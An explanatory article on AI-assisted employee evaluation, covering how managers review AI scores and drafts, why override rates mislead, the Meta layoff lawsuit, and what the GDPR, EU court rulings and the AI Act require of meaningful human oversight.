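# Human oversight and emotional intelligence in AI-assisted employee evaluation

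## How AI is used in employee evaluation and where people take part

In most organisations, supervisors evaluate the people who report to them. A supervisor reviews some months of work, chooses a rating, writes an assessment and discusses it with the employee. The result often affects pay, promotion or dismissal. In AI-assisted evaluation, an algorithm or a language model produces part of the material for that judgement, in the form of a score, a ranking or a text. Many employers keep a "human in the loop", which means that a person must act before the system's output takes effect. That person may check the records and rewrite the assessment, or may only click "approve". Only clicking "approve" is nominal review, a formal step that is unlikely to change the result.

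### Scoring algorithms and language models

A scoring algorithm weights records in a fixed form, such as calls answered or customer ratings, and combines them into a number. If an employer bases a support agent's score 60% on customer satisfaction and 40% on speed, an agent who takes the hardest cases will score lower on both, because her customers are angrier and she works more slowly. The formula doesn't account for how hard the cases were. More elaborate systems learn their weights from past data, but they too can use only recorded information.

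The measure may also be poor. Andrew Whyatt-Sames, an organisational psychologist whose firm UptakeAI works with companies that deploy such systems, described a case in People Managing People's *Continuous Performance Feedback Sounds Transformative*. Three months into a deployment at a business of 2,000 people, a line manager had agreed with the software that an employee was a "strong communicator" because there was data behind the label. The model used meeting attendance to measure communication, and nobody had told the managers. This is one consultant's anecdote, but the fault is hard for a manager to spot because "strong communicator" sounds plausible for almost anyone.

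A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce likely continuations. A manager supplies notes and an instruction, and the model returns fluent paragraphs. Its errors are typically invented details. The job site Indeed, which sells hiring services, warns managers that a draft might say "Sharon" missed 25 days of work when she missed only five, or when the data held nothing about attendance. The false sentence reads as smoothly as the true ones around it. Missing context is also a problem. Matt Poepsel of The Predictive Index, a company that sells workplace assessments, told People Managing People that using such a system was like asking a friend for advice about a boss the friend has never met.

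A language model can also return a number or choose between two people when asked. In the Manhattan Institute's *How Fair Are AI Decisions About People?* (2026), David Rozado of Otago Polytechnic tested such choices, including promotions and layoffs, while swapping demographic details such as gender between the candidates. He found that those details can influence which person the model picks.

### One appraisal from start to finish

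An appraisal begins with records. At Tailor Brands, a company that helps entrepreneurs set up and run businesses, each exchange between a support agent and a customer creates a "ticket". Sweeney (2026), in *AI Can Evaluate Staff. Should It?*, reported that managers there used to read a portion of the dozens of weekly tickets, and that software now analyses every ticket every day. Records of office work are more scattered. Review platforms draw on Slack messages, project trackers and goal systems, according to HRD's *The one thing AI feedback tools can't account for*. Some employers collect much more. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, an OECD brief, covers monitoring software that tracks location, work speed, fatigue and the tone of calls and emails.

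At this stage, people decide which records count. An employee who can see her own record can correct it or add to it, but she can also change her behavior to make it look better. Whyatt-Sames writes that this problem appears about six months into a deployment, when staff have worked out what the system tracks and begin to post more check-in comments and tag more objectives, whether or not anyone finds them useful.

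The Tailor Brands software then uses the tickets to score each interaction and summarize the agent's actions. Other employers' tools rank staff on a leaderboard. A manager can open the records behind a score to check whether it makes sense. At Tailor Brands, managers typically read an employee's highest- and lowest-scoring tickets. This is a sensible use of limited time and should catch tickets that the software scored far too high or too low. It is less likely to catch an error that shifts every score by the same amount, or a bad exchange that the software scored as average.

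The drafted text may come from the score, the manager's notes or colleagues. Accenture, the consulting firm, has built a "feedback coach" into Microsoft Teams and the personnel system Workday. According to Fortune (2025), employees rate one another after a project on a scale from "great work" through "neutral" to "needs improvement", and the tool helps them turn the rating into written comments. A three-step rating carries very little information, so any specific detail in the comment has to come from the colleague. The person's job at this stage is to compare each statement with what happened and to cut, correct or discard the draft.

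Someone then has to set the rating, commonly a grade from one to five. Software can propose one, but some employers forbid managers to rely on it. UNC Charlotte's *What Not to Do When Using AI for Employee Evaluations* (2026) bars the university's managers from relying on AI for ratings or decisions, pasting in text they have not reviewed, and letting AI embellish an employee's performance. The same rules tell managers not to enter confidential details and to keep their prompts general. This protects the employee's privacy, but it also means the model lacks the facts it would need to write anything specific about her, so the manager must add them afterwards.

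The rating then informs decisions on pay, promotion or dismissal. Software may use it to recommend a raise or list people to dismiss, and a manager, a personnel department or a committee can consider what the rating left out. Earlier mistakes are hard to see at this stage. For example, if attendance at meetings was used to measure communication and produced a score of four out of five, the committee that sets the bonus sees only the score and not how it was measured.

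In the review meeting, the manager explains the result to the employee. A language model can supply talking points or help the manager rehearse. The employee may mention something no system recorded, such as a colleague's long absence that doubled her workload. The manager can adjust the rating in response only if the employer has not already fixed it.

An employee who still disagrees may appeal, usually to a more senior manager or the personnel department. The software can contribute a record of the input data, the resulting score and any changes people made, if the employer kept one. Whoever hears the appeal needs to understand that record and have the power to change the outcome. The OECD's survey raises some doubt about both. Among the surveyed managers who use software to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff, 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said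 they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations.

### Who does what

Employers divide these steps between manager and software in five main ways.

| Arrangement | What the software does | What the manager does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | Nothing, or storage of records | Gathers evidence, writes and rates | The manager's own bias and patchy memory |
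| AI draft, manager approves | Writes the first version | Checks, edits and signs | Approval without checking |
| Manager's draft, AI polish | Rewrites for tone or clarity | Supplies the facts and the judgement | Changes of meaning that pass for changes of style |
| AI score as advice | Computes a score or ranking | Sets the final rating | Too much deference to the score, or too little use of it |
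| AI alone | Scores and issues the result | Nothing before the result takes effect | Nobody catches an error in time |

Real systems mix these. Tailor Brands uses AI scores as advice but expects its managers to give the feedback themselves.

It matters whether the manager or the AI drafts first, because a manager who writes first has to form a view of the employee before seeing the software's. A manager who receives a finished draft only has to find nothing wrong with it, and Whyatt-Sames observes that most managers treat an AI summary as a draft to approve. Tiffany Keller Hansbrough, a professor of leadership at Binghamton University, told Sweeney that AI should not write comments on a person's performance at all, partly because it "didn't see the performance", though she would let it edit a manager's text for tone. However, managers do not see most of the performance either, and software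 that has processed every ticket has covered more of it than a manager who sampled a few, although tickets cover only the part of the work that leaves a written record. Even editing can change the meaning of a manager's text, since a request to make a sentence stronger can turn "usually meets deadlines" into "consistently meets deadlines".

Much of the research on how employees react to these arrangements uses vignette experiments, in which participants read a randomly assigned version of an imagined situation and say how they would respond. One group might read that a manager wrote their review and another that an AI did. The reviews are identical, so any difference in the groups' answers comes from the stated author. These experiments are limited because participants are predicting their feelings about an invented review, with no salary or working relationship at stake.

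Three outcomes recur in these studies. Trust is willingness to rely on an evaluator. Acceptance is willingness to take the evaluator's assessment as valid and act on it. Procedural justice is how fair people think an employer's decision process was, regardless of the result. An employee can judge these differently. She may trust her manager but still reject this year's assessment, or resent a small bonus but still think the process was fair.

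### Why employers want these tools

The most obvious reason to use AI in employee evaluation is to save time. Hu (2025), in *Unlocking Employee Potential*, a paper funded by the accountants' body CPA Ontario, points to the work of compiling and summarising data from many sources, which a language model can do quickly. Accenture told Fortune that in about nine months its employees had used the feedback coach more than three million times, that the amount of feedback had risen by 89%, and that around 95% of workers said it saved them time. These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure the quality of the feedback. Whyatt-Sames reports that when companies audit the extra feedback such systems generate, they find it shorter, more formulaic and harder to act on.

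The other reason is that human ratings are not very reliable. Researchers test them by measuring how closely two supervisors agree when they rate the same people, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). The long-standing estimate, which *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability* cites, is about .52. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) puts it at .68 for non-managerial jobs and advises against using a single average for all work. Even at .68, an employee's rating depends a good deal on who her supervisor is.

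The written part of evaluations has problems too. Textio, which sells AI writing software to HR departments and so has an interest in the finding, analysed more than 23,000 reviews from 250 American workplaces. Fortune (2024) reported that reviewers had described nearly a third of women as opinionated, compared with 4% of men.

Whether software does better depends on the information it has. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model, rate people in three settings. When it graded the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies, it reproduced the habits of human raters, including leniency, the tendency to rate people higher than their work warrants. It gave the lowest grade to 0.2% of the executives, although it had been told to give that grade to the worst fifth. Rating five executives at once raised the share only to 0.8%. Rilke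 and Sliwka suggest that this leniency came from the human writing the model was trained on, because people tend to write kindly about others in public. In a second study, the model graded job applications that another copy of it had written to five set levels of quality. Its grades were again too high on an ordinary scale, but when it saw five applications together and was told to sort them into fifths, it came close to doing so.

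The third study used objective data. Online workers had typed out ten pages of text from hard-to-read images. Raters saw a worker's result on one page and the average for all workers, then estimated that worker's overall success rate from 0 to 100. Human raters gave scores nearly ten points higher when they knew the score would set the worker's bonus, while the model's scores did not change. The model's errors were also smaller than the human raters', by about 9 points without the bonus and 13 with it. The case for algorithmic rating is therefore strong where work yields a clear count and the employer knows how everyone else did. Typing text from images is an extreme example of such work, and the average manager's or designer's job is more like those of the chief executives.

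### How many managers use AI in reviews

*Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* (TechRadar, October 2026) reports the most direct recent figure, from a survey of 1,000 managers by a company called Headway. In that survey, 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review, and 27% had used it to help word uncomfortable conversations. TechRadar compares the 33% with 41% in a similar survey a year earlier, but these were different surveys, so the gap is weak evidence of a decline. *Performance Review Playbook (+ AI Toolkit)*, from the marketing-software company HubSpot, reports a similar level of use among about 300 marketers, both managers and their staff. Of these, 35% said they had used AI in their review process, and 35% said they paste in a draft and ask AI to make it stronger or more specific.

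Much higher figures come from a 2025 survey of 1,342 American managers by Resume Builder, a site that offers résumé tools. It reported that six in ten relied on AI for decisions about their staff. Of those, 78% used it to determine raises, 77% promotions and 64% terminations, and more than one in five managers frequently let AI make the final decision without human input. The percentages for raises and dismissals cover only managers who already use AI for decisions about staff, not managers in general, and they don't show what "using AI to determine" a raise involved. NewsNation's *Managers are using AI to determine raises, promotions, layoffs* points out that organising figures for a review is very different from asking ChatGPT whether to fire someone.

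Personnel departments give a more modest picture. SHRM, an American association that sells membership, training and events to HR professionals, surveyed its panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found AI in 39% of HR functions, mostly for recruiting; performance management was not among the four commonest uses, the last of which stood at 14%. (SHRM gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another.)

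Official surveys cover more than AI. The OECD asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers about software for setting targets, rewarding good work, sanctioning poor work and keeping leaderboards, much of which may not use AI. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firms used at least one of these tools, compared with an average of 35% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 11% in Japan. Across all six countries, tools for rewarding staff were more common than tools for sanctioning them (23% against 14%). The totals depend heavily on which tools are counted. When the OECD includes software that instructs or monitors workers, its European average rises to 79%, while a study for the European Commission, reported by Desmarais (2025) for Euronews, found that a quarter of Europe's workplaces use algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers traditionally made.

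Managers who use public chatbots on their own initiative probably account for part of the gap between what managers and personnel departments report. The Predictive Index surveyed 399 managers and 208 business leaders in July 2026. According to CIO Dive, 72% of the managers found public AI tools useful in preparing for difficult conversations, and 44% had typed employees' names and performance details into them. Only 45% of the organisations had a written policy on AI in performance management. When a manager drafts a review in a private chatbot window, the employer has no record of what the software proposed, so nobody can later check how much of the judgement was the manager's.

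## What separates substantive human review from nominal review

A substantive review requires a manager who has the information, skill, time and authority to reach a different result, and who uses them. She may still agree with the software, as long as she would have noticed and acted if the rating had been wrong. A record that she clicked "approve" doesn't show whether she read anything first, or whether her employer would have let her change the rating.

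Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, drew on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to work out when a person who supervises an AI system actually reduces its risks. They concluded that the person needs four things:

- causal power, meaning the ability to change the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see what is wrong and what would fix it;
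- self-control, meaning the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive;
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to do the job properly.

A reviewer needs all four, so full authority does not help someone who has no information. Sterz and colleagues add that effectiveness is a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. Their argument is conceptual, draws on other researchers' experiments, and concerns high-risk AI in general, not appraisals.

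### Six conditions and how they fail

In an appraisal round, these general requirements come down to six practical conditions.

The reviewer needs evidence beyond the score. If a manager receives a score of 2.8 out of 5 and an explanation that a language model wrote from the same data, the two will agree even if the data are wrong. She needs the underlying records, and she also needs to know what is missing from them, such as a month of sick leave. Sterz and colleagues recommend log files and explanations of a system's outputs. These can help a manager spot a badly chosen measure, but she won't learn about the sick leave from them if nobody recorded it.

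The manager also needs to be competent in both the work and the software. A manager who took over the team three weeks ago can't tell whether "handles complex cases well" is true, and even one who has run the team for years may not know what the software counts. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which practice with a system's mistakes helped people find such mistakes later. An employer could give managers old drafts with known errors to practice on before the review round begins.

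Enough time is the easiest condition to check. If a manager has twelve direct reports and needs half an hour to read each person's records, the job takes six hours. If the drafts arrive on Thursday afternoon and are due on Friday at noon, she will skim. Software can pick out the cases that most need a person's attention, but then nobody looks at the errors in the rest.

Even managers who have enough time to check a system's output may accept it without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. Sterz and colleagues note that this is most likely when a system is usually right, since it is then rational to attend to other things. A manager who has found nothing wrong in nine drafts has little reason to read the tenth closely, and can slip into what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

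The reviewer must have the authority to change the result. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence. One example is a comment box that nobody reads. Another is letting managers change any rating when the personnel department restores the software's score if the two differ by more than a point. Quotas are a less clear-cut case. If a department may give only three top ratings, a manager can raise one employee only by lowering another, so she has some power but cannot correct two low scores at once.

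The manager must also be free to disagree with the system without a penalty, even one as small as extra paperwork. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written justification, a busy manager with mild doubts will probably agree. Sterz and colleagues similarly argue that people who doubt they could explain an override (a decision to depart from the system's proposal) may avoid making one if they would have to file a report. A manager's other duties can also discourage disagreement. If she has to keep her team's bonuses within a budget, she has a reason not to correct a score that is too low.

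People in badly designed oversight jobs may also override a system just to feel needed, according to Sterz and colleagues. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), based on design workshops and research on what makes work satisfying, proposes designing the role so that people are more likely to want to do it well. It concedes that design may not stop a reviewer with a conflicting interest.

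The last condition is that the review comes before the decision takes effect. Sterz and colleagues count reversing a faulty decision as oversight, so a late correction still has some value. But once the employer has divided the bonus pool and told everyone their ratings, making a correction means finding new money and admitting an error. A manager who first sees the scores after payroll has processed the raises can do little more than support an appeal.

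### Green's critique of oversight rules

Many employers will meet only some of these conditions. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that a weak review can be worse than none. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world, many of which call for limits on fully automated decisions or for human discretion.

Green argues that people do not reliably catch algorithms' mistakes, so a rule requiring oversight does not prevent the resulting harm. The rule still makes the algorithm look safe, so agencies adopt systems that should have faced more scrutiny, and they can avoid accountability when something goes wrong. Green calls this a loophole that gives people "a false sense of security".

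Green wrote about governments, but an employer could use the same loophole. If an employee complains about her score from the software that measured communication by meeting attendance, the employer can answer that her manager approved it. The manager had no way of knowing how the software produced the score, but the manager's approval makes it look as though somebody checked. The employer then has less reason to fix the measure.

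Green's first step has a good deal of support. Sterz and colleagues, summarizing the research, report a lack of evidence that combining people and systems reliably produces better decisions than either would make alone. Some people accept wrong outputs, while others override correct ones because they trust themselves too much. Remedies such as training, or showing how confident the system is, have had inconsistent effects. It is also ironic to ask people to oversee systems that employers bought to make up for those people's failings.

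Sterz and colleagues nevertheless find the evidence mixed. In some studies, human operators identified automated systems' errors, and researchers now know more about what helps them do this. In one promising design, the system produces a set of possible answers that has a chosen probability, say 95%, of containing the right one. If the set contains only one answer, the system uses it; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. Restricting the choice in this way made final decisions more accurate on certain tasks.

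For appraisals, this would mean software that proposes a rating of "3 or 4" and leaves the choice to the manager. This is difficult because the system needs past cases with known correct ratings to work out how many ratings to offer, and most jobs don't have them. The manager also couldn't give a 2, even when 2 was right.

A second reply draws on Sterz and colleagues, who argue that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A manager who could not have known about the faulty measure is therefore not responsible for it, whatever she signed, but an employer that knew and could have fixed it is. This removes the moral cover that Green describes. Sterz and colleagues caution, however, that their definition is not a blueprint for legal responsibility, and the law has its own tests of human involvement.

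Green proposes requiring evidence that people can oversee a particular system before anyone relies on them to do it. Sterz and colleagues' conditions are compatible with this, since they describe what a capable reviewer would need. The second step of Green's argument is also much weaker if the employer can show that its reviewers catch errors. The disagreement is then largely about facts an employer could measure.

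### Why the override rate is a poor measure

How often managers change the software's proposals is an obvious measure of human review, but it can mislead, as simple arithmetic shows. A rate near zero looks like rubber-stamping, and a higher rate looks like independent judgement.

Suppose the software gives a wrong rating in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors. She also spoils a share *f* of the correct ratings by changing them to wrong ones. The share of ratings that are wrong after her review is

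*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first part is the errors she missed, and the second is the errors she added. If every wrong rating she changes becomes right, her override rate is *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

If software is wrong 10% of the time, 100 of every 1,000 ratings are wrong and 900 are right. The table compares three imaginary reviewers.

| Reviewer | *c* | *f* | Errors corrected | Correct ratings spoiled | Override rate | Final error |
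|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.2 | 0.02 | 20 | 18 | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| Ben | 0.7 | 0.02 | 70 | 18 | 8.8% | 4.8% |
| Cara | 0.3 | 0.10 | 30 | 90 | 12% | 16% |

Cara overrides the most and has the worst result. Her review raises the share of wrong ratings from 10% to 16%. Ana makes almost no difference, because she introduces nearly as many errors as she corrects. Ben cuts the errors by about half. An employer that looked only at override rates would rank Cara first.

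A review improves the ratings only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she adds. If *e* is the share of the software's ratings that are wrong, *c* the share of those she corrects, and *f* the share of right ratings she makes wrong, then *c*/*f* must be greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. When the software is wrong 10% of the time, the threshold is 9. Ana's ratio of 10 and Ben's of 35 are above it, but Cara's is 3, so her reviews make the ratings worse.

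The threshold rises as the software improves. If the software is wrong only 2% of the time, the threshold is 49, and even Ben raises the share of wrong ratings, from 2% to about 2.6%. So many ratings are already correct that spoiling 2% of them adds more errors than he fixes. A reviewer who was useful last year may therefore do harm after an upgrade, even if he reviews the same way. He would need to override only where he has strong evidence.

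The formula counts all errors equally, though a rating that wrongly gets someone fired is much worse than one that wrongly earns her a small bonus. It also doesn't distinguish ratings that are too high from ratings that are too low. If half of the software's wrong ratings are too high, a lenient manager who never lowers a rating can correct at most half of the errors, however carefully she reads. An employer should therefore check how many overrides raise a rating and how many lower one.

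More seriously, the formula assumes that a correct rating exists and that someone knows it. For much of an appraisal, nobody knows the correct rating, and reasonable supervisors can disagree about whether a designer deserves a 3 or a 4. An employer can still estimate *c* and *f* for the parts it can check, such as days absent, deadlines met, and whether the rating follows its own written standard.

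### Better ways to measure a review

An employer can estimate *c* by inserting known mistakes into some of the drafts and counting how many the managers catch. It should also include drafts verified as correct, because a manager who objects to everything will catch every planted error. The share of verified drafts that managers wrongly change is an estimate of *f*.

The planted errors need to resemble the software's real ones. Reviewers can easily catch a false number of absences if the attendance record is one click away, but a wrong label such as "strong communicator" is much harder to catch. A test made up only of easily checked errors would make the reviewers look better than they are.

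Small samples also make the catch rate imprecise. If managers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. One manager with eight direct reports can't supply enough cases, so the employer has to pool results across many managers. It also has to keep planted errors from reaching employees or their files. A practice round with last year's drafts avoids that risk, although managers may read more carefully when they know it is a test.

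Time per case is easy to record, but it is useful mainly for detecting bad reviews. A manager who opens twelve assessments and approves them all within ten minutes has not read the records behind them. Spending forty minutes on each doesn't show that she read them, since she may have been away from her desk. A log of which records she opened is more informative. If an employer sets a minimum time, some managers will probably just leave the window open until the time has passed.

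A stronger method is to have the manager enter her own rating before she sees the software's. Sterz and colleagues explain that people who see a score first anchor on it and then tend to notice the information that fits it. In their example, a judge who sees that software rates a defendant as high-risk becomes more likely to reach the same conclusion. A manager who commits to her own rating first can better judge whether the software's score is reasonable.

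This also gives the employer a useful record. Suppose a manager's first rating differs from the software's in 30 of 100 cases. Her review adds nothing to the final ratings if she then switches to the software's rating in all 30, and the software adds nothing if she never switches. If she switches in only some, the employer can look at those cases and ask what persuaded her. The method takes time, and Sterz and colleagues report that people are less willing to accept the system when they have to think about a case for themselves first. The first rating will also reflect the manager's own biases, so a disagreement does not show whether she or the software was wrong.

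Recorded reasons help answer that last question. "I disagree with the score" is little use to a later reviewer. "The score counts March as a month of low output, but she was on approved leave" includes a fact that the reviewer can verify and that the software may have missed. Because accountability can discourage overrides, employers should ask managers for a short reason whether they agree or disagree with the score, so that neither choice is less work. Managers can have a language model write their reasons, so someone needs to compare a sample of them with the records.

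None of these measures is enough alone. For most employers, I would start with a first rating and a short reason in every case, and add planted errors once a year. The rating and reason leave a record for each employee, which matters if she later challenges the result.

### Who decided Meta's layoffs

A current lawsuit shows how hard it is to tell afterwards who made a decision. In April 2026, Meta announced it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its workforce. On 13 July, 26 of the employees selected for layoffs sued in federal court in California. All of them had taken protected leave, such as medical or parental leave, according to ABC News' *26 Meta employees sue, alleging layoff picks hit workers* (2026).

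The employees allege that AI systems scored and ranked staff for the layoffs. In the complaint, quoted in the Institute for Employment Studies' *AI and inclusion* (2026), they deny that the list came from "the considered judgment of managers who knew the work". *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) lists the systems they name, including an internal assistant called Metamate, "second brain" agents trained on employees' own messages and documents, productivity scores based on keystrokes and screen content, and dashboards showing how much each person used AI. The employees say Meta did not pause these systems during leave, so their scores fell while they were away.

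Meta denies this. CXM's *Meta Says Humans, Not AI, Made Its Layoff Decisions* (2026) describes a sworn declaration made on 23 July by Linh Doan, one of Meta's HR directors. Doan stated that "AI did not select anyone for termination", and that Meta did not use AI to calculate performance scores or rank employees. According to the declaration, business leaders chose whom to lay off using criteria that Meta had set in advance, such as job level, past performance ratings, location and specialised skills. The leaders could not depart from those criteria or see who had taken leave.

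Hiding leave from the leaders protects employees from anyone who would hold it against them, but a leader who saw a low rating could not ask whether leave had caused it. This does no harm if the ratings were fair, but the people making the selections lacked the evidence to notice if they were not.

The ratings matter to the dispute because people could have chosen every name on the list and still have relied on ratings that penalised absence. Doan wrote that one scientist, who was on parental leave when Meta notified him, lost his job because he had performed less well than the colleagues Meta kept. She added that Meta had kept 13 people in his group who were on leave or had recently taken it. CXM points out that the declaration does not address whether employees' use of AI tools had affected their ratings. *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*, a Reuters analysis by Wiessner,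 reports that Meta has denied basing performance reviews on employees' use of AI tools.

No court has decided which account is true. On 17 July the judge, William Orrick, refused to halt the layoffs. He found that the case raised "serious questions", but held that the employees could later win compensation for most of their losses through arbitration, a private process for settling disputes. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* (2026) notes one possible exception, the loss of immigration status. Four of the employees held visas that Meta sponsored, and Orrick ordered the company to explain why it had selected them.

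Orrick also observed that the employees "were not in the rooms where it happened". They had no evidence to rebut Meta's account, and he said he was bound to accept that account at that stage. Wiessner explains that the employees had also signed agreements to arbitrate workplace disputes individually. Arbitration is confidential, so even if one of them obtains records showing how Meta made its selections, other employees may never see them.

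At a hearing on 24 August 2026, Judge Orrick said the Meta employees were unlikely to win a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have preserved their jobs and benefits. *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports that the evidence so far had not persuaded him that they would probably win. He thought their claims were likely better suited to arbitration, where they can ask for an independent audit of Meta's layoff decisions.

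## What the law requires of human involvement

European, British and Californian law all restrict employers that let software make serious decisions about staff without a person being meaningfully involved. An employer can avoid many of these restrictions by showing that a manager made the decision, so their scope depends largely on what counts as a manager making it. Newer rules, such as the EU's AI Act, also require employers to appoint overseers with suitable training and authority.

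### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so an employer can breach it even if the employee never invokes it.

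Dismissal meets the third condition, and losing a promotion or a large bonus probably does too, but a rating that affects nothing else may not. The regulation's definition of profiling expressly includes using personal data to analyse or predict someone's performance at work, so it covers software that scores staff.

An employer may automate a significant decision only if a contract with the employee makes this necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the employee explicitly consents. Consent is a weak basis at work because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. An employer that relies on contract or consent must at least let the employee obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

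An employer might try to get round the word "solely" by having someone click "approve". Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection regulators, known as WP251, oversight has to be meaningful and not a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the software's profiles without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

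A decision is not solely automated if a person reviews it and takes other factors into account before deciding, according to a passage quoted in slides on Zwenneblog (2022), a Leiden University law blog. A manager who compares a score only with the data that produced it does not meet this test, because she has considered no other factor.

### When a score is itself the decision

The SCHUFA case was about a loan, but it matters to any employer that buys scores from an outside company. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had scored her, it described its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the lending decisions.

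The Court rejected that last argument. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself a decision under Article 22. The Court was worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

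Suppose an employer buys performance scores from a software company and reviews the jobs of the 50 lowest-scoring employees. If managers dismiss 49 of them, the score has played the determining role, regardless of who signed the dismissal letters. It is much harder to argue that the score played this role if managers dismiss 20 after looking at each person's work. The Court did not set a percentage, so the cases in between are uncertain.

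It is also unclear how far the ruling applies when an employer runs its own scoring software. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly, which favours the employee, but part of its reasoning depended on three parties being involved. An employer that calculates its own scores can't say that somebody else holds the explanation.

After the SCHUFA ruling, an employer whose managers rarely override a score should keep other evidence that the managers reviewed the cases, such as their own first ratings and recorded reasons.

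A second ruling covers what an employer must explain once a decision counts as automated. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of its judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer must be able to understand which of her data were used and how. Giving her the algorithm isn't enough, but it may help to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

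A useful explanation of an appraisal might be, "Your score was 2.4. It would have been 3.1 if the system had left out the six weeks you were on leave." The employee can check this and object to it. A list of 40 inputs and their weights would probably be less useful to her.

A company that considers the details a trade secret must give them to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. National law may not set a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

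These explanation duties apply to automated decisions. An employer that proves a manager made the decision may therefore owe the employee less information about the software, even if the software's score influenced the manager. Article 86 of the AI Act is broader, since it also covers decisions that people make on the basis of a high-risk system's output.

### What Uber could not show

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cut off their income from the app. Uber told the Amsterdam District Court that its software only flagged possible fraud and that a specialist team then investigated each case. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*, the company said the team followed internal protocols and two employees had to agree to each deactivation. The court accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

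The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the ruling, Uber claimed that staff on its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand. The judges held that Uber had not shown this to be much more than a symbolic act. Nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

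The two courts heard much the same account of the review but reached opposite conclusions. The district court relied on Uber's description of its procedure, while the appeal court wanted evidence that the procedure had made a difference. Requiring two signatures was not enough to show this, because the second person may also simply approve the result. An employer defending an AI-assisted dismissal would have a stronger case if it could show which records the manager read, what the employee said in reply, and how often managers had rejected the software's proposals.

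The ruling was about access to information and did not restore anyone's account. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court found Uber had wrongly refused requests from three of the four drivers, and that its trade secrets argument did not justify a complete refusal.

On the same day, the court ruled against Ola, another ride-hailing company. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the case reports that the drivers' requests included their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and information on how Ola allocated journeys. The court repeated that oversight must be more than a token act and ordered Ola to disclose enough for the drivers to understand or challenge its decisions. The ruling is less useful for determining what makes a review adequate, because the summary describes a dispute mainly about these scores, not the work of a review team.

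### The AI Act and the Platform Work Directive

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Annex III lists the high-risk systems, including those intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour or to make decisions on promotion or termination. The Act covers these systems even when a manager treats the software's score only as advice.

Article 14 is about the design of a high-risk system and binds mainly the company that supplies it. The person overseeing the system must be able to:

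- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it.

Article 26 requires the employer that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. It must also keep the system's logs for a suitable period of at least six months. An employer with annual reviews should keep the logs longer, because an employee who gets her rating in December may need to check a score from January.

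Some writing tools may fall outside these duties. Article 6 exempts certain systems that do not pose a significant risk, such as those that only improve work a person has already completed. An employer could argue that this covers a tool that corrects the grammar in a manager's finished review. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so software that scores an employee's performance from her data would not qualify.

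An employer that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to rate staff may change the chatbot's intended purpose and become its "provider" under Article 25, with the heavier duties of a supplier. The case is harder when a manager pastes notes into a public chatbot on her own initiative, because the employer may not know about it.

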